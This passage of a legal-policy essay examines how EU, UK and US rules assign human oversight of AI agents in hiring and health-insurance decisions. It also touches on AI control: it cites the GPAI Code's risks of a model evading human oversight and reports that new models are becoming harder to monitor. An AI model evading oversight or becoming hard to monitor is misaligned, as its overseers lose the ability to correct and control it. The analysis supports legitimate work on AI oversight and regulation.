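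If the manager's use is only misuse, the agent never becomes a high-risk system, and no company owes the applicants the oversight that Articles 14 and 26 require. Misuse may breach the employer's contract with its supplier, but the applicants are not parties to that contract.

In the amendment of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council set out in more detail what the original provider must do when another company takes over its role. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the new provider. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it must, among other things, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. They think this partly addresses a real problem, which is that the original provider can't foresee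 every risk that arises once someone connects an agent to particular tools in a particular workplace.

The original provider doesn't have to give this help if it clearly specified that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Given this exemption and the Commission's draft, the cooperation duty will rarely apply to general-purpose agents. Under the draft, a provider already counts as the provider of a high-risk system unless it excludes high-risk uses. If it excludes them consistently enough to satisfy the Commission, it will usually also qualify for the exemption.

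An employer that repurposes a restricted agent may therefore take on all of a provider's obligations without any right to the information it needs to meet them. This effectively prohibits such use, and a lawyer would advise the employer to buy recruitment software instead. But it deters only employers that know about it, and a manager who types a request into a general-purpose agent may not know that her company could become its provider.

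The duty to cooperate should matter more for narrower products. If a company sells a document summariser and says nothing about high-risk uses, a customer that adapts it to assess benefit claims could demand the documentation and technical access.

### Whether Article 14 can work for an agent

Classifying an agent as high-risk achieves little if nobody can supervise it in the way Article 14 describes. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) depend on a form of control that is difficult to establish over agents. Overseers must be able to follow a system's behaviour in real time to monitor it and interpret its output, and they can override or stop it only if its actions can be halted or reversed.

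They doubt that either assumption holds. Agents work faster than people can read, sometimes alongside other agents, and researchers have only a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. Someone has to specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is hard when a system meets new situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and after some actions there isn't one. Supervision is also expensive, and it removes some of the independence that customers pay for.

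Gardhouse and colleagues open their article with an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to suit employees' tastes, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. By the end of the month it had lost money. Months later Anthropic repeated the experiment with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

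An overseer who approved each of those sales separately might have seen nothing wrong with a small discount, because the problem was the pattern across sales. This supports the claim that agents are hard to follow action by action. But anyone who read the accounts at the end of the week would have noticed the losses. Article 14 requires abilities that are "appropriate and proportionate", and the draft European standard accepts retrospective review as a form of oversight. The law therefore relies less on overseers understanding an agent's actions in real time than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest.

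The point about reversal is harder to answer. Retrospective review works for a vending machine because the losses are small and the owner bears them. It works much less well for a job applicant who is rejected and takes another job two days later. Because a person presses Article 14's stop button, nobody has to specify its trigger in advance, but that person has to be watching at the right moment.

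The three researchers also identify two gaps in how the Act assigns duties. First, a company that builds an agent on another firm's model needs detailed information about that model to help users interpret outputs and detect failures, and they consider the Act's disclosure rules insufficient to provide it. Second, they find that deployers have only minimal obligations to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. VDE, the German engineering association, however, counts carrying out those measures among a deployer's duties. The researchers and VDE agree that a deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, so their difference will matter most where those instructions are vague.

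The European Commission is more confident about the Act and considers its existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model sufficient to cover agents. The Commission is right about scope, and Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems. But they object that the requirements are hard to meet once they apply. For example, an email sent by an agent is hard to recall even if the Act covers that agent.

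The Commission says it may develop strategies for the risks of agents if necessary, and it has invited bids for technical work on evaluating their safety and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions and AI agents in November 2026 as possible subjects for their future advice.

Nannini and colleagues take a position between the two. They set out twelve steps for complying with the Act, and think a provider of agents can comply unless a high-risk agent's behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. Drift matters legally because the Act distinguishes changes that the provider anticipated from a "substantial modification" of the system. If an agent changes as it accumulates memory and feedback, and nobody can reconstruct how, the provider can't show which kind of change occurred.

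For other agents, they recommend first listing every external action the agent can take, every data flow, every connected system and everyone it affects. They also recommend enforcing the limits on an agent's permissions outside the language model. In the CV task, the email software could block every rejection until a named person releases it, whatever the model produces. The overseer would not need to understand the model's reasoning to control the one step she can't undo.

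This answers much of the criticism well, at least for an agent built for recruitment, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose agent. The provider can list the tools it supplies, but not everyone affected by a product that customers may use on any website or folder. The approach also works by taking away some of the agent's independence, a drawback that Gardhouse and colleagues predicted. A provider of an office agent could probably satisfy Article 14 for hiring, but the result would be more like conventional recruitment software with an approval queue.

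### The rules for the underlying model

The extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk do not depend on an agent's purpose. Like the other rules for general-purpose AI models, they have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament. The provider of the model behind a restricted office agent may therefore already have to manage the risks of the model's autonomy, even though the agent isn't high-risk and the high-risk rules don't yet apply.

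The Act gives little practical detail on managing systemic risks. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after nine months of work by independent experts and more than a thousand participants. Following the Code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in other ways. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, and say that following the Code creates a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's research service, however, says that only harmonised standards create that presumption, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

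Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Code's safety chapter in detail. A provider of a model with systemic risk must always examine four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- offensive cyber operations;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

The provider must test the model in ways that bring out what it can do in practice, including inside an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. The sources of risk that the provider must consider include the model's capacity to learn as it works, to collude with other AI systems and to evade human oversight. The provider must also consider how much humans will oversee the model once it is in use.

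The provider then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using tiers based on the model's capabilities and a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If the risks are unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Independent outside evaluators play an important part in this process.

These duties address autonomy more directly than Article 14 does, but they do not require a person to oversee each of an agent's actions. The provider assesses the model as a whole for large-scale harm and mostly chooses its own safeguards, if it can justify them as appropriate. Gardhouse and colleagues find that, apart from a brief reference to making a model's reasoning visible, the Code contains almost no specific measures for overseeing agents, such as emergency stops or model-level oversight protocols.

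The Code uses "oversight" for part of how a company manages systemic risk, which could mislead a reader who comes to it from Article 14. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each provider must assign four responsibilities within its organisation: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

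A biased ranking of the eighty CVs might fall outside the model-level rules. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that discrimination is not among the four dangers that every provider must examine, although researchers have found that CV-screening systems built on language models disadvantage candidates by gender and race. If a laboratory treats such bias as a problem of how customers use its model, the main protection comes from the high-risk rules, and a consistent set of exclusions can keep those from applying.

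The Commission has begun to use its powers over model providers. Uuk reported in November 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

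## The European right not to be judged by a machine alone

If an employer gives eighty job applications to an agent whose provider has properly excluded hiring from its intended uses, the AI Act's oversight duties may protect none of the applicants, but Article 22 of the GDPR still can. Article 22 concerns the decision and the person it affects, so its protection does not depend on how the provider describes the agent or how the agent's risk is classified. It has applied since May 2018, while the AI Act's duties for hiring software do not start until December 2027.

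### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely on automated processing", including profiling. It is worded as a right, but lawyers read it as a ban. In *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, Helbing describes it as a prohibition in principle that protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine decision. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023, and Bristows concludes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that Article 22 applies even if nobody invokes it. It therefore covers an applicant who never learns that software rejected her, though she is unlikely to complain.

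The duty falls on the controller, the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When an office agent ranks applicants, the employer is normally the controller, and the agent's provider usually only processes the data on the employer's behalf.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by ending a contract or refusing a state benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's recitals give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Rejecting a job applicant therefore clearly qualifies, while choosing which advertisement to show someone normally would not.

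The exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent are narrow. The contract exception applies only if the solely automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing the contract. A law authorising such decisions must lay down suitable safeguards, and consent must be explicit.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

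Recruiters will struggle to use any of these exceptions. An employer that could ask someone to read eighty CVs can't easily argue that a machine's decision was necessary. Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who wants the job is in a poor position to refuse. The remaining exception requires a specific law, and most employers will not have one to rely on.

Human review can therefore serve two purposes, as *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local authorities, explains. If a person takes a real part before the decision is made, the decision can fall outside Article 22 altogether. If a person reconsiders it only afterwards, the review is a safeguard for an automated decision that an exception already permits. Without an exception, an employer cannot make a machine's rejection lawful by offering an appeal.

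### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case began when a German bank refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, because of a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, she then asked SCHUFA to erase data it held about her. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice in October 2021 whether SCHUFA's scoring fell under Article 22.

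SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision. If the Court had agreed, OQ would have had difficulty getting an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as the decision-maker.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected the argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The German court's account of the facts was important to this holding. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the CJEU's observation that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and concludes that the involvement of bank staff made no difference as long as they followed the score. The CJEU did not decide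 whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. It sent the case back to Wiesbaden to determine whether a German exemption permitted the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The ruling concerns a credit agency and a separate lender, whereas an employer that uses an office agent both produces the ranking and acts on it. A court could limit the judgment to cases with two organisations, but the reasoning transfers fairly easily. If a bank's power to ignore the score did not stop the score from being the decision, a manager's power to ignore a ranking should not stop the ranking from being the decision, at least if she almost never uses that power. The employer's position is arguably weaker than SCHUFA's, because it can't claim that another company made the decision.

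A recruitment firm that ran an agent and sold the scores to employers would be much closer to SCHUFA's position. If its clients drew strongly on the scores, the firm would need its own exception, even though it never rejected anyone.

"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold. A manager who follows the ranking every time resembles the bank in the case, and one who overturns a third of it probably doesn't. Between those two, how often she changes the outcome is useful evidence but not conclusive, because a careful reviewer of a good ranking would also change little.

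### When human involvement is meaningful

European regulators have concentrated on what the reviewer does. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU-wide guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A junior employee who may approve decisions but not reject them would not count.

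The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition, under which human oversight is meaningful if it is active and improves the quality of the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). Read strictly, this would exclude a diligent reviewer who read every file without improving the decisions. The definition is a sensible aim for someone designing an oversight process, but a court would find it hard to apply to a single rejected applicant.

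In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or customer ratings that were too low, and permanently closed some accounts for persistently low ratings. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while suspended, so even a temporary suspension counted as a significant effect.

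Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which were a large part of the case.

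The decision shows that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive, but it does little to define meaningful review. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated in the investigation, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority therefore did not have to decide how much a reviewer would have needed to read.

The United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which examined how employers use automated recruitment tools, gives employers a more useful account. The test in its *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Most of the employers thought they passed because hiring managers saw the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO disagreed because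 it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

In the ICO's main case study, software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she studies the greens, reads some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. In another example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can consult their CVs, before deciding. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even though the software ranked the candidates first.

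The ICO therefore applies the test to each candidate separately, so one recruitment round can contain both human and automated decisions. It also rejects the argument that choosing the scoring criteria counts as human involvement, because the people who chose them did so long before anyone applied and could not have affected a particular result. UK guidance does not bind EU regulators, but the ICO's position closely matches the European guidelines, and the ICO says it predates Britain's recent change in the law.

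The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### The office agent and the sixty rejections

If the office agent scores eighty job applications, drafts rejections for the bottom sixty and sends them without human review, Article 22 applies because the decisions are solely automated and significantly affect the applicants. The employer probably has no exception. Article 22 applies even though the provider sells the agent for any task and its terms of service forbid hiring. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that a recruitment agent triggers, separately from the AI Act.

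Suppose instead that the agent waits for approval and the manager approves all sixty drafts at once. A human has now taken the last step, but the result is the same under the ICO's approach and the European guidelines, because she had the authority to change the decisions but did not consider them.

She will probably read the top twenty applications closely, because she has to choose whom to interview, and skim the one-line explanations for the other sixty. She would then be making the choice among the twenty herself, but the agent would still be deciding the sixty rejections. To decide those herself, she would have to open those applications too. At three minutes each, that would take three hours, which is much of the time she hoped to save.

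An agent might leave out applicants before it ranks anyone, a problem that scoring dashboards mostly avoid. It might skip four CVs it could not open, or set aside applicants whose job titles it did not recognise. Those people would be missing from the spreadsheet, so a manager who reviewed every row would never see them. An employer that wants to rely on her review needs to check that the spreadsheet lists as many applicants as applied.

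Monday's repair of the ordering software involves no decision about a person, so Article 22 is irrelevant. Whether it applies to Wednesday's claim depends on the stakes. If the agent decides alone, the effect of refusing a customer €15 for a late parcel is hardly comparable to losing a job, but the effect of refusing to pay for repairs to a flooded house may well be. The rule can therefore apply to an agent for one message and not for the next, which suits a general-purpose product better than a classification fixed before sale. The employer must therefore notice when an ordinary request has become a decision about someone.

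Article 22 has its own serious gap. If an employer gives a person a meaningful role in the decision, the rule no longer applies, and the applicant loses the right under Article 22 to contest the decision. The software may still have heavily influenced the manager, who may trust it too readily. The legal test is mostly whether a human review took place, though a review is worthwhile only if it is done well.

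### The Commission's proposal

The data-protection part of the European Commission's November 2025 package would loosen Article 22. It would rewrite the right as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The conditions match the three existing exceptions, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would remove the main obstacle to using the contract exception. An employer could argue that it needed to choose among applicants in order to hire one, and the argument would no longer fail just because a person could have read the CVs.

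There is a reasonable case for the change. Under the present wording, a lender that decides thousands of small loans online cannot be sure whether "necessary" means that the decision must be necessary for the contract or that automating it must be. If the lender responds by paying someone to click through the results, the borrower gains nothing and the loan costs more. A lawful automated decision with a proper right to challenge it may serve the borrower better than a nominal human review. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission presents the wider package as a way to cut costs, with savings of €5 billion by 2029.

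But under the change, a human would become involved only when someone objects. Rejected applicants often do not know why they failed, and many would not challenge a prospective employer even if they did, so those who never object would lose the most.

Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute also conclude that the package weakens workers' data rights, according to a November 2026 report that the German news site netzpolitik.org lists under *Digitaler Omnibus*. According to the report, the Commission made the proposal without a comprehensive impact assessment. Access to data matters for Article 22 in particular, because a worker usually needs the company's records to show that nobody reviewed her case. A digital-rights group helped Uber's French drivers seek data about the decisions that affected them, and the Dutch investigation followed.

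The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must still settle a final text with the European Parliament. The Council chose to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council's overall position retreated from simplification, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, saw it as a weakening of data protection. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 applies as it stands.

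### Britain's new rule and the parliamentary committee

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in national law after leaving the EU, has already gone further. In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Most solely automated decisions no longer need one of the three exceptions. Instead, since 5 February 2026, an organisation that makes a significant decision this way must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

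An employer in Lyon that lets its agent reject sixty applicants is therefore probably breaking the law, while one in Leeds may do the same if it provides the safeguards. The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or automate the decisions and apply the safeguards. This approach is more honest than a rule that encourages token approvals, and it gives applicants rights they can use, but it depends on employers admitting which option they have chosen. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the ICO's central finding that many employers are likely relying on solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires.

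While the bill was before the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that the change removed the general prohibition and left individuals to enforce their rights, where companies previously had to show why automation was permissible (Clement-Jones, 2025). The stricter protection would survive only for decisions based on sensitive data such as race, religion or health. A decision based on a postcode would get the weaker safeguards, although postcodes can also produce discriminatory results. He was right about the shift in burden, and his warning of more decisions "without human oversight" is accurate for anyone who does not ask for a human, which is likely to be most people.

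Unlike the EU text, the Act defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement", but it lets ministers specify when involvement is meaningful. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned before the bill passed that a government could use this power to waive restrictions where a human cannot practicably influence the technology. Agents that act too fast for a person to intervene would be obvious candidates for such a waiver.

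The British safeguards, like Article 22, stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved. Huq proposes using an older rule to fill this gap for public authorities. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, the education secretary ordered a council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools because he doubted that it could select pupils in time without the teachers' cooperation. He lost because he had not found out whether the council could do so. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must likewise make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. The argument is persuasive, but courts intervene only when no reasonable authority would have been satisfied with the inquiries made, and the duty does not apply to private employers.

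In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter view of the human role. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the Committee's conclusion that having a person in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. The Committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must also be allowed to act on that view and able to do so in the time available.

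Under the Committee's test, it matters whether a manager sees the agent's score before or after she judges the application. If she sees the score first, she may read every page of the CV and still not form an independent view. She could meet the test more easily by judging the application first, but then the agent would save her very little time. The ICO's example of acceptable review, in which a recruiter weighs up the tool's recommendations, may therefore not meet the Committee's test.

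The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The criticism applies to EU and British rules on automated decisions, which hold the employer responsible even though the agent's provider designs the approval screen. The Committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026) reports that it also wants organisations to disclose when they use AI systems with significant effects on people. Disclosure would help rejected applicants more than almost any refinement of the word "meaningful", since they can't ask for a human if they don't know a machine was involved. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee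 on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments.

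## American rules that a clinician must decide health insurance denials

European and British law leaves organisations to work out how much a person must do before a decision counts as human, but American health insurance rules are more specific about who that person must be. In California, a doctor or another qualified clinician must make any insurer's decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Similar rules apply in several other states and in parts of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Because the refusal of care triggers these rules, they apply however a software provider markets its product.

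### How insurers use software to judge treatment

American health insurers generally pay only for treatment they consider medically necessary. They may check this before treatment (prior authorisation), during a long course of care, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many people receive their Medicare benefits, made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, as Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

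Health insurers can use software to approve requests that meet their guidelines, flag bills whose procedure doesn't fit the diagnosis, or predict how many days of nursing care a patient will need. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, most of them for prior authorisation and related reviews. Because this is a share of insurers, it is weak evidence of how many refusals the software produced. Monahan, a law professor, adds that insurers use trade-secret claims to shield these tools from scrutiny, so patients will rarely know what part the software played in their cases.

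### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

Cigna's PxDx software compares procedures with diagnoses. Patients sued in July 2023, alleging that the company used it to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law required, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Doctors took part, but the complaint, as Potter describes it, alleges that PxDx let them deny claims in batches at about one a second. At that speed, they could not have opened the patients' files.

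No court has decided whether this happened. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let the case proceed in March 2025 but dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs, with permission to amend them. InsuranceNewsNet reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. A patient who receives a refusal isn't told which program handled the claim, although the insurer knows.

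By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, which is permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

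UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving hospital. Potter writes that it compares the patient with a database of about six million others and gives a number of days. It uses that number to calculate what the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) calls a target discharge date. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

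The 90% error rate that critics often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than the rest, so we can't infer that 90% of all denials were wrong. Reversal rates are also high across Medicare Advantage, where patients and doctors appealed about 12% of prior authorisation refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals.

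The allegations about staff are more relevant to human oversight. According to internal documents cited by Potter, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, or about five hours for a 20-day stay. The complaint says that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. If so, employees risked their jobs by departing from the prediction, even though they were formally allowed to.

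A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of any stricter policy that came with it. UnitedHealth's Optum division says that nH Predict only supports care and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary. UnitedHealth Group denied the main allegations again in September in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

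The court dismissed most of the original claims because federal Medicare Advantage law overrides them. Two contract claims survive, and they depend on whether the insurer kept a promise in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to disclose performance reviews and pay data for the medical directors and care coordinators who worked on these claims. Those records could show whether the company penalized doctors who disagreed with the software.

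In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in September the court extended one expert deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

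### What California's law requires

California's legislators responded to reports of this kind with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. The California Medical Association, the state's main doctors' association, sponsored the bill and cited news coverage of health plans' algorithms, according to its *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024). Doctors have a financial interest in fewer denials, though their patients often share it. The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and it has been in force since January 2025.

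Under the text reproduced by AGORA, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved" may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

Software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds, even in part. It may assist with a review if it uses the patient's own history and circumstances and doesn't rely solely on a group dataset. That condition would rule out a tool that set a discharge date only by comparing the patient with others, but a tool that added a few facts from the patient's chart might pass. The plan must also ensure that the software doesn't discriminate, and must periodically review its accuracy. Another clause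 requires that the software not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient, but no plan could guarantee this if a court read the clause literally.

The Act also normally gives a plan five business days to decide on a request for future or continuing care, and at most 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. When the plan refuses a request, it must explain the clinical reasons in writing and give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Any doctor who receives a refusal can therefore call the reviewer who signed it and ask what they read. This may discourage careless signing more than a general instruction to beware of automation bias would.

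The Department of Managed Health Care enforces these rules against health plans, and the Department of Insurance enforces a parallel set against disability insurers that cover medical expenses. The director of the Department of Managed Health Care may penalize a plan for each failure, though the Act sets no amount. A wilful violation by a health plan is a crime, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1120* (2024). The director must examine compliance during periodic on-site surveys of each plan and discuss it in the survey report. Plans must keep their software open to inspection.

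Those surveys could produce good audit evidence, but the health-plan provisions don't require a plan to report how long its clinicians spend on a denial or how often they disagree with the software. An inspector would have to request the records to find out.

### The office agent at a health plan

Suppose the company that uses the office agent is a Californian health plan, and Wednesday's message comes from a doctor who wants ten more physiotherapy sessions for a patient. The agent opens the patient's file, reads the plan's guidelines, concludes that four sessions are enough and drafts a reply. Cutting ten sessions to four modifies the request on medical grounds, so SB 1120 applies. The manager cannot authorise the letter unless she is a licensed clinician competent to judge the case.

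The Act covers any software tool that a plan uses for this kind of review, so it applies even if the agent's terms of service forbid medical use. Its definition of AI expressly allows for systems with different levels of autonomy. If the plan works through another company, it must still ensure compliance, and a contractor that carries out the reviews must also comply.

A company that only licenses the agent to the plan does not review treatment, and SB 1120 gives it no duties. The law has no equivalent of the design duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The plan must keep the tool open to inspection, so it may try to get suitable controls and documentation by contract. A large laboratory that sells the same agent to thousands of companies may refuse to negotiate, in which case the plan would have to use something else or accept the legal risk.

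ArentFox Schiff points out that nH Predict predates the current generation of agents and expects more disputes as insurers adopt agents. Unlike a simple scoring tool, an agent can also prepare the file that the clinician reads. If its summary omits an earlier treatment that failed, the clinician may consider the case carefully and still get it wrong. The Act requires her to consider the patient's clinical history, and a summary arguably isn't the history, but the Act does not explicitly require her to open the original records.

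### What the rule leaves open

The Act probably lets software approve treatment by itself. Although one sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could include approvals, it refers back to a provision about denials and modifications. Another provision lets a plan's staff approve requests without a licence. This is sensible, because the patient gets the treatment her doctor requested. But clinicians may then see only the requests that software did not approve, which encourages them to defer to the software and deny treatment (automation bias).

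The rule also doesn't apply to refusals on administrative grounds. Software can reject a request because the patient's coverage has lapsed, the plan excludes the service or a form lacks a code. Administrative and medical grounds are not always easy to separate. If the procedure on a bill doesn't match the diagnosis, someone may have typed the wrong code, or the insurer may be judging which patients need the procedure.

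An agent could also ask the doctor for more records. The plan may request only what is reasonably necessary, and it must tell the doctor and the patient what is missing, but its deadline to decide runs from the day it receives the information. An agent can send hundreds of these requests in a morning, far more than a person could write, and each one postpones a decision without denying anything.

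SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, but a clinician who signs one refusal a second cannot have reviewed a doctor's recommendation and a patient's history. The practice alleged against Cigna would therefore break the Act. It would be harder to decide whether a clinician who spent forty seconds on an agent's one-page summary had complied. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires a human to sign off on the AI's proposal without specifying what that means. California's Act at least lists what the clinician must consider.

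Insurers could afford proper review. Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken about 530,000 hours, or about a year's work for 270 full-time reviewers across the whole industry. The true figure would be higher, because clinicians would also read cases that they ended up approving.

The largest gap is that state rules, however they are worded, don't reach the many health plans in which employers pay workers' medical claims themselves. Schwarcz notes that only the federal government can regulate these "self-insured" plans. Monahan adds that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, displaces much state law while offering patients only limited remedies. Two Californians with the same illness and the same denial may therefore have different rights, depending on how their employers fund their insurance.

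### The federal rules for Medicare

Federal rules require a physician or other appropriate health professional to review each Medicare Advantage medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it. The decision must be based on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes, according to JotPsych's *In Medicare Advantage, AI can't issue medical necessity denials alone*. A plan that set a discharge date solely from a prediction about similar patients would break both this rule and California's.

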